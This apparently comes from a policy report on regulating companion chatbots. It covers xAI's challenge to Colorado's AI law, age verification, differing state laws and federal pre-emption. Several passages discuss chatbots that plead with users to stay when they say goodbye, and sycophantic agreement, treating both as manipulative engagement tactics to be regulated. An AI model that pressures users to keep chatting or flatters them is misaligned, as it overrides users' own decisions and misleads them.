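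In its suit against a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems, xAI argued that an AI model is a form of protected expression (LexisNexis' *Trump Administration’s Challenge to CO’s AI Law & More* (2026)). The Justice Department joined the suit but argued instead that the law violates equal protection. After the parties asked for a delay, a judge suspended enforcement in April 2026 without deciding who was right (Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026)). If xAI's argument succeeds, it would protect companies from Colorado's law and also from any law that required chatbots used by the public to be neutral as the White House defines it.

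These problems arise mostly in the United States. European courts also protect expression, but they ask whether a restriction is proportionate to its aim, which gives legislators more room to regulate.

### Adults who want a clingy companion

A 50-year-old who lives alone, knows that her companion is software and looks forward to talking to it every evening may not want a legislature's help. Companions relieve loneliness for some people, at least for a while. Novelists and television writers have long used cliffhangers to keep their audiences. The law lets adults gamble, drink and stay in bad relationships, so it seems odd to stop a chatbot from saying it will miss someone, especially if the officials who object to it are not lonely themselves.

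The best reply to the objection from adult choice is that respecting a user's choices includes respecting her choice to leave. When she types "I have to go", she has made a decision, and a chatbot's plea to stay is an attempt to change it without giving her a reason. In the experiments, most people who stayed after a plea soon repeated that they were leaving. A rule that makes the chatbot accept the first goodbye upholds the user's own decision. It isn't paternalistic in the usual sense, because no official decides how long she should chat.

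A user who enjoys the drama could turn it on in the settings. Suppose a million people use the app and 50,000 of them want a character who begs them to stay. Changing the setting might take each of them half a minute, a one-time total of about 400 hours. If the plea keeps everyone else on the app for an extra 80 seconds a night, they lose about 21,000 hours nightly. The effect would probably fade as people got used to the plea, but the default would still matter unless the effect faded almost completely.

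This reply doesn't justify every rule. Adults who want a chatbot to remember them, flirt with them or agree with them are getting what they asked for, so these features don't override any decision they have expressed. To restrict the features for adults, a lawmaker has to argue that they harm people who want them. That argument is paternalistic and needs much better evidence than the small and mixed effects found so far. Sycophancy is the hardest case, because users may want both honest advice and a chatbot that takes their side, without noticing that they can't have both. Telling them how the model was trained, or offering a blunter setting, respects their choice better than a ban does.

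### Checking everyone's age to find the children

A company has to determine who is a minor before it can treat minors differently. If it asks for documents, adults have to show them too. In December 2025 a federal court blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores verify every user's age, because the law was too broad to survive strict scrutiny (Ruderman (2025), in *Texas App Store Age Law is Enjoined*). The judge compared the law to requiring every bookshop to check every customer's age at the door.

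Age checks pose a greater privacy risk for chatbots than for bookshops, because an identity document attached to an account could link a named person to months of messages about an affair or an illness. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which a contractor had handled in connection with age checks.

Companies have less intrusive options, but each has a cost:

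- **Asking for a date of birth** collects little, but a 12-year-old can lie.
- **Estimating age from behaviour**, as OpenAI does, avoids documents for most people but requires software to analyse their use.
- **An age signal from the phone** tells the app only which age group the user belongs to, though it fails when a family shares a tablet.
- **A digital token** lets a trusted body confirm that someone is over 18 without telling the chatbot company who they are. Adults without official documents may be unable to get one.

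Age estimates can still push many adults towards showing identity documents. Suppose a service has 100 million adult users and 10 million minors, and its software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It will treat five million adults as minors and 500,000 minors as adults. The misclassified adults will have to choose between a restricted chatbot and an identity check.

The simplest way to avoid having to know users' ages is to give everyone the protections that hardly any adult would object to. California's SB 1119 allows this approach. It works well for stopping chatbots from pressing users to stay when they say goodbye, but badly for the one-hour session limit, which many adults would hate.

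American courts disagree about how far age rules may go. The Supreme Court upheld age checks for pornography sites in 2025 and let Mississippi enforce a broader law on social media while a lawsuit continued. Bluesky and Nextdoor then said they would block visitors from Mississippi, according to Bloomberg Government's *NetChoice Sues Virginia Over Social-Media Age-Verification Law* (2025). In June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors, a ruling that Masnick and Gellis' blog attributes to moral panic. The same month, a judge in Nebraska blocked requirements for age verification and parental consent but left in place a dashboard that lets parents monitor their children's accounts (MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026)).

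The ruling against Virginia's law matters most for chatbots. The law limited under-16s to an hour a day on social media unless a parent agreed, much like California's coming default for companions. The judge found that it depended on content because it exempted sites for news, sports and games (Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026)). Judge Davila, by contrast, let California enforce a one-hour default that applies to a type of feed, whatever its subject. A chatbot law is safer if it also defines the product by how it works. Long lists of exempt purposes, such as customer service or technical help, make a law easier to challenge.

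### A different law in every state

State chatbot laws differ on what counts as a companion, when to show a notice and who can sue. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026) reports that lawyers expected enforcement to increase. Rules meant to restrain big companies can protect them from competitors, because a large company can spread the legal fees over a billion users. A start-up with ten employees might spend as much on lawyers as on an engineer, or stay out of some states, as Bluesky did.

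This is a good argument against needless variation, but most of the American laws don't contradict one another. A company that shows every user New York's notice and removes the eight tactics listed in Washington's law everywhere complies with those parts of both laws. It loses some freedom in states with weaker rules, but it doesn't need a separate product for each state. Some rules also cost far less to follow than others. Letting people say goodbye takes little money to implement, while checking ages and staffing a crisis team are expensive.

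Real conflicts are more likely between countries than between American states. For example, the EU's proposed limit on what chatbots remember about minors clashes with the duty in China's draft to detect dependence, so a company serving both markets would need a different memory system for each.

Differences between state laws are also somewhat useful while there is so little evidence. If Washington bans the pleas and a neighbouring state doesn't, researchers can compare what happens to users. A single national rule written in 2026 would have committed every state to the same guess.

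### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state laws (pre-emption), but a president generally can't do so by executive order. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and called for a federal law to override many of them. Under the order, the proposed federal law would exempt state child safety laws. That exemption doesn't expressly stop the task force from suing over a state law on children's chatbots, though a suit would be politically awkward.

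Despite the order, states were increasingly regulating AI six months later, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The Justice Department's intervention in a case against Colorado's AI law seems to have been the first attempt to invalidate a state law under the new policy, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

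On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In return, the largest laboratories would have faced audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and unions and consumer groups opposed it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Its effect on chatbot laws would have depended on the meaning of "development". A rule requiring an on-screen notice governs how a company offers its product, but a ban on training models to prolong conversations looks like a rule about development. The draft could therefore have blocked the training ban, which is the rule most likely to survive a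 free-speech challenge.

Days later, the White House offered to support the Kids Online Safety Act, protections against AI replicas of real people, and federal age verification if Congress overrode state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that free-speech groups objected. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that combined a duty of care for AI companies with pre-emption of state AI laws and a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

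None of this had become law by early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on the most advanced AI, including one from Trahan. None would override stronger state laws. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections to leave the patchwork of laws in place, but thinks they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight.

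The form of a federal standard matters more than whether one exists. A federal minimum could require the same AI notice and crisis referral in every state and let states go further, which would remove much of the pointless variation between state laws. A federal maximum that contained no rules for companion chatbots would remove state protections without replacing them.

Exempting only child-safety laws would give states a reason to write every chatbot rule for minors, even a rule against chatbots pleading with users, which would suit all ages. Companies would then have to find out which users were minors, and adults would have to give up some privacy for protections that didn't cover them.
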